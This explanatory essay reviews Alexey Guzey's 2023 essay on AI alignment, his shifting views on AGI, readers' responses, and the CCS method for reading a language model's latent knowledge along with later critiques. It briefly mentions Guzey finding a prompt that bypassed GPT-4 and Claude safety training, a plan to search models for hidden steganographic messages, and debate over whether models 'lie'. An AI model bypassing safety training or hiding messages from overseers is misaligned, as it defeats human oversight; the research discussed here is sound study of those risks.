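# Alexey Guzey's essay "AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry"

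## Who is Alexey Guzey, and how have his views on AI changed?

Alexey Guzey is a blogger and a critic of scientific institutions. On 25 April 2023 he published *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, a short essay on the research field that tries to keep AI systems doing what people want. He had dismissed the field for years, but in the essay he argued that it was becoming a real science. Most of his writing is about other subjects. His home page lists an attack on the errors in Matthew Walker's book *Why We Sleep*, a year-long investigation of how the life sciences work, and a call to abolish the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. He became executive director of New Science in 2021, according to his *Guzey September/October 2021 updates*. In *2025 updates*, he describes its mission as building new institutions of basic science.

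AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. In 2023 the most important systems were large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train such a model to predict text across an enormous body of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody knows how long people will be able to do that as the systems improve.

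Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines it a little more strictly, as AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

Two communities, LessWrong and effective altruism, did much of the early arguing about whether AGI would be dangerous. LessWrong is an online forum that grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on rationality and AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and part of it came to see AI as a threat to human survival. In the 2023 essay, Guzey complains that both communities had worked on the subject for a very long time with almost no results, and that leading figures in alignment seemed hostile to anyone who challenged their ideas. He had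 separately accused William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, of misrepresenting evidence in the book *Doing Good Better*.

### From decades away to imminent

Guzey's fullest record of his opinions on AI is *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, a timeline he wrote in 2024. He had meant to write about why he no longer believed in AGI, but then remembered that he had already changed his mind about five times and decided that a list of the changes would be more honest.

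Guzey first thought seriously about AI in 2017, when he wondered whether he could solve the strategy game StarCraft II and then build AGI. A university class and a set of online lectures discouraged him, because machine learning researchers seemed uninterested in how learning or intelligence works. By the middle of that year he had concluded that AGI would need ideas from neuroscience or biology that nobody yet had, and was therefore decades away. This was one of his biggest reasons for going into biology and science reform.

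In 2019, game-playing programs briefly made Guzey more optimistic about AI. OpenAI's system beat the best team at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top StarCraft II players. Then he watched a Ukrainian broadcaster's long analysis of AlphaStar's games. The program seemed to win through superhuman speed and control of its units, with little strategy. It sometimes attacked rocks when there were enemy units to attack. Human players do this only by misclicking, but AlphaStar had started out by imitating human games, and it kept the habit even after training against itself. In 2020, a video by Yannic Kilcher, a commentator on machine learning, strengthened Guzey's doubts. Kilcher argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, stored its training text and blended pieces of it back together.

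Guzey says his views on AI changed in 2022. That August, he went to a futurist conference where some people expected AGI within three to five years. An AI researcher there persuaded him that most alignment research was really bad. This fit what he had always thought, but he was starting to find the short timelines believable, and if they were right, bad alignment research was a danger to the world. The same month, he tried DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and felt that human artists were finished and everyone else would soon follow.

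That autumn, Guzey and the researcher Jacob Buckman planned to train a neural network to play chess like people rated 1000, 1100 and 1200 on the Elo scale, then test whether it could play like someone rated 1300. Guzey expected this to work somewhat well, because he thought the network would have learned what it means to be a better player. He dropped out after a few weeks, when friends in alignment convinced him that it was morally wrong to do research that makes AI more capable. Buckman finished the experiment, and the network did not generalise at all. Guzey ignored this evidence against his new faith in neural networks, and wrote in 2024 that he should have taken it more seriously.

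In November 2022 Guzey got access to an early version of GPT-4 and became convinced that GPT-5 would be AGI. He thinks a video by Robert Miles, who makes films explaining AI safety, finally persuaded him that AI threatened humanity's existence. Miles showed a system that had learned a different goal from the one its designers intended, in a setting Guzey found fairly realistic. In December Guzey wrote down several predictions, the main one being that the world would be unrecognisable by 2031.

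In his newsletter *November 2022 Updates* (2022), Guzey asked whether any reader had thought seriously about AI timelines and ended up outside a range of 5 to 20 years, or thought about alignment and ended up outside odds of 1% to 99%. According to the timeline, he had by then started to dismiss anyone who did not think AGI was imminent. The newsletter, with its wide ranges, is more measured than that account, so he may remember the change as sharper than it was.

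### Where the essay falls

In January 2023, Guzey committed himself to alignment after deciding that OpenAI would be "the last company" and that he must join it to help prevent a catastrophe. On 5 April, Guzey (2023), in *Q1 2023 updates*, told subscribers that technical alignment took up most of his thinking time. He had found a two-sentence prompt that bypassed the safety training of both GPT-4 and Claude, and he wanted to hire an assistant to look for steganography (messages hidden in ordinary-looking text) in the two models. He published the essay on 25 April. In June, Guzey (2023), in *April-May 2023 Updates*, presented it as a reversal after years of dismissing the field.

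In the essay, Guzey says his biggest reason for thinking that alignment was becoming real was a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues on finding out, without human labels, what a language model knows. Yet he mentions neither the paper nor the essay in the 2024 timeline. The omission is a little strange, because he lists other posts of his own there, including one on alignment from October 2023. He also names *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, by Vincent Micheli, Eloi Alonso and François Fleuret, as his favourite machine-learning paper of 2022, the year the Burns paper appeared. He doesn't mention Burns in the newsletter of 5 April either, although he quotes two passages there that he used again in the essay, one from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and one from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner.

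Guzey may have changed his mind about AI before he found the Burns paper, but its absence from his timeline is only weak evidence of that. In the timeline he explains why he came to fear AI, and in the essay he explains why he thought the field could finally make progress. A person can fear AI without believing that the field can make progress. By December 2022 he already felt that he should work on alignment because it was "clearly the most important thing", a reason that doesn't depend on good papers. He also compiled the timeline after losing interest in the subject, when a paper that once excited him may not have seemed worth including. And he doesn't say when he read the paper, so he could have read it before he committed himself in January. It seems safest to treat the paper as his evidence for a claim about the field, because only the essay supports it as an explanation for his own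 change of heart, and he gives other explanations in the timeline.

### Losing interest

The conviction lasted a few more months. In May and June 2023 Guzey kept trying to get ChatGPT to follow simple instructions such as "don't give up if you fail", but he could not make it persist. He came away with a deep feeling that language models have no idea what people are asking them to do. He called them Chinese rooms, after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. This was a lot to infer from one kind of failure, since a model could understand an instruction and still lack the training to carry it out over many steps.

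His view of the danger also changed. In February he had praised the "shoggoth" meme, which draws a language model as a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, as possibly the greatest alignment advance of the past year. About six months later he began to think of models as imitators of personas. Because those personas came from text people had written, he thought the frightening parts were only "human shadows". By August he could no longer imagine a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and he was comparing belief in AGI to the doom cults of the last two thousand years. He still followed the research. That month, in *July 2023 Updates*, Guzey (2023) linked to an Anthropic finding that as models grow more capable, the reasoning they write out becomes less faithful on most tasks studied. By September, though, he had lost all interest in working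 on alignment.

Guzey grew more sceptical in 2024. He had used GPT-4 "religiously" when he coded every day, and he stopped using it once he stopped coding. He calls this the single biggest datapoint for him, though it may reflect the change in his work more than the model's limits. He thought that language models were very useful for tasks close to their training data, such as code, and no use for research or real writing. He also pointed to their mistakes on two simple questions, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger and how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". He concluded that neural networks were not reasoning, so work on them was bringing AGI closer only indirectly.

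By this time he doubted that AGI was a coherent idea. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve specific problems, which would make "solving intelligence" in general a meaningless goal. In a comment that Guzey added to the post without answering it, the blogger Alvaro De Menard objected that people do rocket science and write computer code, although evolution didn't prepare them for either.

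He also listed reasons to dismiss his views. He has done very little technical research or engineering in any field. He dislikes doing work that someone else could do, and AI had become crowded since 2022, so he might have talked himself into finding it unpromising. He also wrote in 2024 that his scepticism was perhaps a way of coping with his failure to join an AI company. By his own account, he had spent a few months at OpenAI in mid-2023 before he "got kicked out in October". He says he returned in January 2025 to a job focused on "high variance talent" and was working on "Special Projects" by the end of that year.

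### Belief in AGI, without the alarm

If that is a reason to discount Guzey's scepticism in 2024, his job is a reason to discount his change of mind in 2025, since he wrote *Why I believe in AGI (again)* while working at OpenAI. The issue for him had always been whether a model understands what it reads or only maps inputs to outputs, and he now thought that it understands.

The example that convinced him was a logic puzzle. In September 2024 François Fleuret, a co-author of Guzey's favourite paper, made fun of OpenAI's o1 model for missing the puzzle's trivial solution, and Guzey laughed along. In April 2025 he tried the puzzle on a newer model, o3, which also got it wrong but found the answer when he asked it to read the question more carefully. Guzey concluded that the model had been able to understand the puzzle all along and had not paid attention. His other examples involve texts that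 ChatGPT could not have seen in training. It answered most of a set of hard comprehension questions that someone had written about one of his pieces, in the style of the US law-school admission test. It also picked out the main point of a short piece he was still writing, after a very smart friend had got it wrong.

The puzzle is the least persuasive of these, since telling a model to look again hints that its first answer was wrong. The model could not have memorised an answer about the unpublished piece, and the author was there to judge, but this is still only one text and one friend. Guzey remarks on how differently he now read evidence he had once collected to show how stupid ChatGPT was. He excused the 9.11 mistake, for instance, because 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software versions and book sections. But the evidence had also changed, as newer models could solve most of the seemingly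 simple tasks he had collected as failures in 2024.

On creativity, Guzey also argues that reinforcement learning, which means trying things and keeping what succeeds, discovers something new whenever it works. OpenAI's reasoning models learn partly this way. His example is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. By one estimate, a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move, and it helped AlphaGo win the game. Guzey still thought "AGI" was a poor concept, because he did not consider even himself generally intelligent. He cannot, for example, multiply 3289 by 5721 unaided.

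Guzey came to believe in AI progress again without returning to his worry about alignment. He argues that AI is in the early stages of an unthreatening kind of self-improvement, in which people pay for AI products and the money funds more research. On this view, AI can keep improving only while people find it useful. One commenter doubted the premise, pointing out that OpenAI was losing money on many subscribers and that investors were covering the difference. Guzey's argument also does not address the problem that troubled him in 2023, since customers can keep paying for work they cannot check.

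Another essay, *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, supports this. Its date is uncertain, but the newsletter directory Reletter's page *Alexey Guzey* lists it among his latest issues and does not yet include a letter he sent in spring 2025, which suggests late 2024 or early 2025. Guzey begins by admitting that the core of his argument is "almost metaphysical" for him. He believes that attention is the most powerful thing in the world, and reasons from there about what people should attend to. Better research could answer his old complaint that alignment researchers had produced nothing useful, but it is harder to see what result would answer this argument. The essay also contradicts the advice of 80,000 Hours, which urges people to move into work on AI risk and says it has helped more than 1,000 do so.

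In November 2026 Guzey still had the existential-risk essay near the top of his home page. The list of AI writing further down began with the 2025 post on AGI and included nothing from 2026. The page also lists the thinkers who inspired him in each period of his life, but for 2023 and 2024 he names nobody and writes that he was "in the intellectual wilderness".

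## What does the essay argue, and how did readers respond?

The essay is about 1,700 words long and offers more encouragement than research. Guzey explains why he found alignment embarrassing, describes three other fields that looked hopeless until they succeeded, and presents one paper as evidence that alignment is following the same pattern. He then urges readers to start working on it.

### A field without results

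Besides the lack of results and the hostility to outsiders, Guzey complains that alignment gave machine learning researchers very little to work on. These researchers usually show progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing methods. Alignment had few practical problems and no solid benchmarks, so even people who wanted to help couldn't prove that they had. LessWrong's enormous essays about superintelligence also put off researchers who were used to mathematical papers. Guzey adds that key figures had made their names with Harry Potter fan fiction instead of technical breakthroughs, a dig at Yudkowsky, who wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

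Guzey thought AI alignment seemed weird and stuck, and wrote that it "basically felt like alchemy". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Is AI alignment a pseudoscience* also compared the field to alchemy before chemistry existed, and preferred to call it a proto-science.

The complaint about benchmarks is the serious one, because any field would progress more slowly without them. The fan fiction has no bearing on whether alignment research works. Guzey more or less admits this later, when he tells readers to ignore the "craziness" because eccentric people are a poor guide to a field's potential. He also overstates the lack of progress. He himself credits the researcher Paul Christiano with developing RLHF at OpenAI, and by 2023 that technique was a large part of what made chatbots usable. His complaint is more convincing if it is limited to controlling systems that are smarter than people.

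### Three fields that looked hopeless

Guzey says that alchemy was starting to become chemistry around 1700, though someone looking at it then would have seen hundreds of years of failed attempts to make gold and could easily have dismissed it. He attributes the change to better techniques and equipment, and to a shift from mystical goals to the systematic study of materials.

His next example is flight. For centuries people died jumping off towers in mechanical wings. In 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might be one to ten million years away, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. Neural networks also failed for decades, and most researchers decided they were useless, when they only lacked computing power. Guzey quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who says that nobody in 2010 could have predicted the next ten years of deep learning,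 except a few diehards whom the rest of the field had dismissed.

Guzey concludes that fields normally begin as speculation, pass through a "pre-paradigmatic" stage in which researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts and methods, and end up established and respected.

Three examples can't support that, because he chose them knowing how they had turned out. To learn how often stuck fields recover, one would have to list the fields that looked stuck at some date and count how many later succeeded. A list for 1700 would include alchemy, but also astrology and the search for a perpetual motion machine, neither of which ever became a science. The examples show only that a long run of failure doesn't rule out success.

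Guzey has a partial reply. Near the end he quotes Gwern again, this time on how a good idea attracts over-optimistic people like moths to a flame. In Gwern's account, all of them fail except the one who happens to arrive at the right moment, and that person's success hides the many predecessors who did the same thing and were unlucky. With this quote Guzey warns about survivorship bias, but only among people pursuing an idea that eventually works for someone. A person thinking of joining alignment also has to consider that the idea may never work for anyone.

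Alchemy is also an odd precedent because the alchemists never made gold. Guzey concedes this and says they discovered a lot of useful knowledge instead. If alignment research turned out the same way, researchers would learn a lot about how AI systems work but still be unable to control systems smarter than themselves. That would be a terrible outcome for someone who believed in 2023 that AI threatened humanity's existence. Flight and neural networks are more encouraging precedents, since people in those fields achieved what they set out to do.

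The change from alchemy to chemistry was also slow. Antoine Lavoisier's work on combustion and the conservation of mass dates from the 1770s and 1780s, and textbooks often treat it as the start of modern chemistry. Someone who correctly guessed in 1700 that the field was about to change would probably not have lived to see it. Guzey thought AGI was imminent, so a transition that slow would come too late to help.

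### One paper from 2022

The precedents show at most that a field like alignment can recover. Guzey's evidence that it is recovering concerns what he calls its key problem, which is how to evaluate AI systems when people don't understand what the systems are doing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (Aschenbrenner, 2023), a post that Guzey recommends in his appendix, gives a good example. A future model is helping to run a business and proposes a long series of actions and a lot of code. The owner wants to know whether the plan would break any laws, but it is too complicated for a person to follow. RLHF wouldn't help, because raters couldn't follow the plan either. The owner could ask the model, but would need a way to tell whether it was answering honestly.

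As far as Guzey knew, nobody had made practical progress on this until 2022, when Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They looked for a model's knowledge in its internal computations, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Guzey was impressed that they used real language models instead of toy ones and needed no human labels. A method that doesn't need people to supply the right answers might keep working on questions no person can answer.

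Guzey calls the paper by Burns and colleagues a proof of concept which shows that "unsupervised alignment" is possible. That is too strong, even if the experiment worked exactly as he thought. Knowing what a model believes would help people check its work, but they would still have to get it to do what they want. The sentence he quotes from the paper describes only an initial step towards discovering what language models know. Later researchers also disputed whether the method finds knowledge at all.

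Guzey's claim that nobody had made progress before 2022 also calls for some caution. He hedges it himself, and after years of dismissing the field, he may have been poorly placed to notice earlier progress.

### Should newcomers skip the literature?

Guzey tells newcomers to "discard history, stop reading the literature, and think for yourself". He thinks most past work on alignment is probably irrelevant, just as most alchemy was to chemistry. He believes that RLHF will not be enough for AGI and that nobody knows how to evaluate a system smarter than people, so newcomers have little to gain from studying earlier work and might find it discouraging.

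Guzey's practical instructions are milder. He tells readers to open a new document, set a timer for an hour and write down everything they think about alignment, even if they feel they have no thoughts. They should repeat this each day until they run out, and only then start reading other people's work. This seems like a reasonable exercise for someone who worries about absorbing a field's assumptions too early, and it takes only a few hours. But his comparison with alchemy weakens the case for telling people to discard the literature altogether.

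Historians would once have agreed with him. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that Isaac Newton's alchemy was "wholly devoid of scientific value", and William Newman, a historian of science at Indiana University, describes this as the mainstream view among historians in the mid-twentieth century (Newman 2015). Newman and Lawrence Principe, a historian and chemist at Johns Hopkins University, have since argued for a very different view. In *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998), they trace part of the old view to a confusion about words. Seventeenth-century writers used "alchemy" and "chemistry" in parallel, but many later historians assumed that "chemistry" had meant something like the modern science and "alchemy" had mostly meant making gold. Eddy, Mauskopf and Newman note that scholars now widely use the old spelling "chymistry" for the whole early modern field.

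Some early chemists were also alchemists. According to Discover's *Isaac Newton, World's Most Famous Alchemist*, Robert Boyle, one of the most famous chemists of the seventeenth century, was a devotee of alchemy, and Newton got his recipe for the Philosophers' Stone from him. The same article credits alchemists with making acids, pigments and new alloys, and with inventing distillation apparatus. Principe says in an article on History News Network that experiment was a hallmark of alchemy.

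This rehabilitation has limits. The same press article describes alchemists as secretive and self-deluded, and their practices as closer to magic than to modern scientific methods. According to *Lead to Gold, Sorcery to Science*, the historian Ferdinando Abbri also disputes parts of Newman and Principe's case for an unbroken continuity between alchemy and chemistry, although he too rejects the traditional view. Still, a young chemist in 1720 who threw out everything the alchemists had written would have lost a lot of practical knowledge about acids and distillation, so chemists needed to read the old work to sort out what was useful.

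Chemists did abandon the goal of making gold. Principe (2015), in *Transmuting Chymistry into Chemistry*, describes how the search for gold, which had been a large and central part of chemistry, suddenly disappeared from the field in the 1720s. He adds that historians know relatively little about how or why this happened. Guzey's account of better equipment and a change of focus is therefore simpler than the history, at least on this point. Historians' uncertainty about this change three centuries later is also a reason to be cautious about announcing a similar one while living through it.

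Guzey's other precedents don't support ignoring earlier work either. The Wright brothers had no formal training, but they read what they could find. Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 to ask for its papers on flight, and the brothers used the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal's lift figures before they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements. If a lack of computing power held neural networks back, as Guzey says, then some of the old ideas about them were already good.

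The two achievements that Guzey praises in alignment also came out of the field he tells people to skip. Christiano, whom Aschenbrenner calls the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, developed RLHF. Aschenbrenner also credits him with useful work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and Burns and colleagues were working on a version of that problem. Guzey could reply, perhaps correctly, that these are exceptions in a mostly useless literature, but a newcomer can find the exceptions only by reading it or asking someone who has.

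Guzey gives an example of how ignoring experts can go wrong. At 17 he tried to prove that the sum 1 + 1/2<sup>p</sup> + 1/3<sup>p</sup> + … could grow without limit for some p greater than 1, assuming that all mathematicians, including his own calculus lecturer, were mistaken. They weren't, and he asks readers not to ask how long he spent on it. He tells the story as a joke about confidence. Ignoring the experts was less risky in alignment, where nobody in 2023 had anything comparable to the mathematicians' short proof that he was wrong.

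### A bet on timing

Guzey is less sure in the essay than in its title, which presents the change as already happening. He writes, "I don't actually know if alignment is turning into 'chemistry' right now!" He says Burns's method probably won't be the one that solves alignment. He adds that the field may remain alchemy for months or years, and that everything people do in the meantime may turn out to be useless.

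Guzey explains this uncertainty with Yudkowsky's remark that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. He thinks something similar applies to solving alignment. It may be that nobody can solve the problem this year, but someone slightly less brilliant can solve it next year because a single variable in the world has changed. People can identify that variable only in retrospect, but the change turns work that would have been alchemy into chemistry.

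The variable was computing power for neural networks and partly a strong enough engine for flight. Guzey doesn't say what it might be for alignment. Aschenbrenner comes closer, arguing that AI models have become advanced enough for researchers to run real experiments on alignment, whereas five years earlier they mostly had thought experiments. This is probably a better reason to think the timing had changed than anything in Guzey's essay, since it doesn't depend on historical analogies or the success of any one paper.

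Guzey concludes that working on alignment is a gamble worth taking because AGI "really does feel to be right around the corner". This conclusion doesn't need his claim that stuck fields normally recover. If a catastrophe is both possible and close, even a small chance that the field is ready could justify working on it. But that reasoning would apply in any year when AGI felt close, whether or not anyone had published a good paper, so it doesn't support the title's claim that alignment is turning into chemistry. It also depends heavily on his feeling that AGI is close, which he doesn't argue for in the essay and no longer had by August.

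Guzey was less guarded when he announced the essay to his newsletter subscribers in June, telling them that alignment was "finally into real science". He added in brackets that "we should really start making progress on it soon", so even then he seems to have thought that most of the progress was still to come.

### Aschenbrenner's post and the response

In his acknowledgements, Guzey thanks Aschenbrenner for critical feedback and for "making me finally write this essay". Aschenbrenner had published his own post about four weeks earlier. It expresses many of the same sentiments, as Guzey says, but explains the lack of progress differently. Guzey saw years of wasted effort, while Aschenbrenner thought that hardly anyone had tried. Aschenbrenner put the number of alignment researchers at about 300, against perhaps 100,000 or more people in machine learning as a whole. He estimated that about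 seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 people were on the team working on how to align superhuman systems. He argued that, with so few people working on the problem, the failure so far is almost no evidence that it is too hard.

Aschenbrenner also reviews each existing research approach before criticising it, and never suggests skipping that research. He is sceptical of Christiano's newer mathematical work, doubts that researchers will reverse-engineer neural networks well enough in time, and expects RLHF to fail on superhuman models. He wants people to think carefully about which methods might still work on such models, then test them on current ones. His example is the Burns paper. He had discussed these ideas with Burns for years and thanks him for help with writing the post, though he says the opinions are his own. His enthusiasm for the paper was therefore not impartial, and because he also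 pushed Guzey to write, the two essays shouldn't count as independent endorsements of it.

Guzey's essay seems to have drawn no substantial public discussion. The technology writer Daniel Jeffries recommended it on X on 30 April 2023, calling it a "great essay". He quoted a sentence about opening alignment to builders and product people as well as mathematical geniuses. That sentence is not in the version now online, so Jeffries may have been quoting an earlier draft or paraphrasing.

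Aschenbrenner's post got far more attention. The comments on it are not replies to Guzey, and many predate his essay, but some raise problems for his argument too. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Jonas Hallgren agreed that the field was not on track and that more people should join it. But he urged newcomers to engage with the existing research first, because it existed for a reason. He said he could almost guarantee that within six months to a year they would find something nobody had worked on. This is close to the opposite of Guzey's advice, though both wanted newcomers to do original work.

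The psychologist Geoffrey Miller questioned whether alignment is possible, arguing that people, companies and countries have conflicting values, so no AI system could be aligned with all of them. If he is right, alignment is closer to the alchemists' search for gold than Guzey suggests. Another commenter replied that an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable result. Guzey could give a similar answer, because his essay begins by describing alignment as stopping AI from taking over or killing everyone, which people could want without agreeing about much else.

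Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected to the phrase "real science" and asked whether Aschenbrenner meant "alchemy-style" machine learning, the field whose methods alignment was supposed to copy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* made a similar point. Progress in deep learning is far ahead of anyone's understanding of it, which the commenter thought was fine for people who only want to make AI more capable. They find out at once whether something worked, can start again when it breaks, and can count a good score as success. But alignment researchers can't learn from experiments whether a technique will work on future models of a new kind, may not get a second try with a system dangerous enough to threaten humanity, and know of no score that guarantees an AGI is aligned.

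This is a good reason not to rely on experiments alone, but it doesn't make them worthless. Kulveit thought the problems of superhuman systems were somewhat continuous with those of current ones, and if so, experiments on current models should teach researchers something. But he expected many solutions that keep a human in the loop to fail, which is why Guzey cared so much about a method that needed no human labels.

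## Did the experiment show what a language model believes?

A language model can give a wrong answer even when it has the information to give a right one. For example, a model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this by looking at the model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes a text.

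### How the method works

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write the question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so exactly one version is true. They run both versions through the model and record the activations for each.

The two records differ because one version ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one is true and the other false. The researchers are interested only in the difference in truth. To remove the effect of the words, they average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract that average from each one, then do the same for the "No" versions.

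They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true. A probe normally learns from examples with the correct answers attached. CCS has no correct answers, so it adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = [p<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − p<sub>no</sub>)]<sup>2</sup> + [min(p<sub>yes</sub>, p<sub>no</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>

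Here p<sub>yes</sub> and p<sub>no</sub> are the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. The first term encourages consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second encourages confidence, since it is small only when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0.

Suppose a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". These add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, so the first term is 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the second term is 0.04 and the loss is 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 for both versions is perfectly consistent, so it would get a perfect score without the second term, which raises its loss to 0.25. To get a final answer, the researchers average p<sub>yes</sub> with 1 − p<sub>no</sub>. In the first example this gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

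If the probe had output 0.2 and 0.9 instead, the loss would still be 0.05, but the answer would be "No". CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues measured accuracy with each group treated as the true one and reported the higher result, which required knowing the correct answers. They also described a way to choose between the groups without labels, in principle. The training used no human labels, which is what had impressed Guzey.

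### The results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten question-answering datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They used up to 1,000 examples from each dataset and about nine wordings of each prompt. For comparison, they asked the models directly. Models often favour one answer whatever the question, so the researchers adjusted the threshold until each model gave both answers equally often.

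CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the corrected direct answers. The average excludes the model T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

The four-point gain was uneven across models. T5 improved by 12.7 points, but the other four models improved by less than two points on average, and one of them, RoBERTa, got worse. A probe trained with correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS closed only about a quarter of the accuracy gap between asking a model directly and training a probe on labels.

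Some of the difference between what the models said and what the probes found arose because the models tended to favour one answer, such as "Yes", and not because they were hiding anything. Correcting for this tendency closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of direct answers, 62.8%, and that of CCS. Other researchers had concluded from disagreements like this that language models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) questions whether that description is accurate.

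Burns and colleagues came closest to studying a lying model in a test with misleading prompts. They put wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping the model would keep giving wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. A footnote adds that UnifiedQA behaved similarly when the earlier questions had correct answers, so the unfamiliar format may have lowered its accuracy. If so, we can learn little about lying from the test, even though the result looks like a probe finding the truth while the model gave wrong answers.

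The probes worked on tasks they had not been trained on, which was a better sign. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained separately for each one. It evidently detected something more general than whether a review was positive.

In a companion post for alignment researchers, Burns wrote that the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say. He guessed that current models represent only something like "what a human would say is true". He did claim that CCS could classify statements surprisingly well without labels, and loosely compared this to mind reading.

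Burns also had a plan for more capable models, which he expected to have only a few "truth-like" features, such as their own beliefs and their representation of human opinion. Researchers could find all of these features and then work out which was which. For example, on a question no person can answer, the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50, while the model's own belief should be confident.

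### Where does the accuracy come from?

Some of the problems were already public when Guzey published his essay, though he doesn't mention them. Fabien Roger had posted a replication of the paper about six weeks earlier, on 13 March 2023 according to the forum index *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Roger used two of the original models and only the datasets where a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

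A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as a separate probe for each, which supported Burns. But Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights were already very accurate. This was partly because the researchers swap a probe's answers when it is mostly wrong, so a probe that is wrong 70% of the time is scored as right 70% of the time. CCS still did better than the random probes, but they are much harder to beat than random guessing.

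Roger then checked whether CCS had found one particular place where the model represents truth. He trained 20 probes in sequence, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. A commenter pointed out that this can happen if many parts of the activations carry copies of the same signal, so 20 accurate probes needn't mean 20 different versions of the truth. But when the probes disagreed, anyone who wanted to know what the model believed would still have to pick one.

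The probes were also less consistent than the method's name suggests. On new examples, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by outputting 0.4 every time. They often rated both versions of a question as true, or both as false, and got the answer right only because they rated the correct version slightly higher. One of the paper's authors replied that testing on new examples was not essential for an unsupervised method. This reply has some merit, because researchers can retrain such a probe on any new set of questions. But it is hard to attribute the probes' accuracy to logical consistency if they are so often inconsistent.

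In May 2023, Scott Emmons made a related point using the paper's results. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most. They applied it to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, and it scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. Emmons concluded that almost all of CCS's performance came from using pairs of opposite statements and that the new loss added little.

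PCA does favour consistency, as Emmons also showed. Let X and Y be a probe's scores for the two versions, each averaging zero after the normalisation. The variance of X − Y is then E[X<sup>2</sup>] + E[Y<sup>2</sup>] − 2E[XY], where E means the average. The first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, and the last raises the total when the scores have opposite signs. PCA therefore also favours confident and opposite scores, so its success is evidence that the CCS formula is unnecessary, but not that the idea behind it is wrong.

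### A probe for the wrong feature

That idea has a more basic problem: truth is not the only thing that is consistent. Imagine one probe that tracks whether an answer is true and another that tracks whether the question contains digits. For four questions, they might give these probabilities to the "Yes" and "No" versions:

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe (yes, no) | Digit probe (yes, no) |
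|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Every pair adds up to 1 and includes a 0, so both probes have a loss of zero, but the digit probe gets only two of the four answers right. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any feature that divides questions into two groups.

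The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that CCS will find them. The digit probe must give a high probability both when there are digits and the answer is "Yes" and when there are no digits and the answer is "No". A reader of the team's forum summary asked how a linear probe could learn this combination. One of the researchers answered that the model seemed to represent the combination itself, and that subtracting the averages did not remove it.

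Their experiments suggest that CCS does find such features. Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews, then trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the CCS probes learned to detect the random word perfectly.

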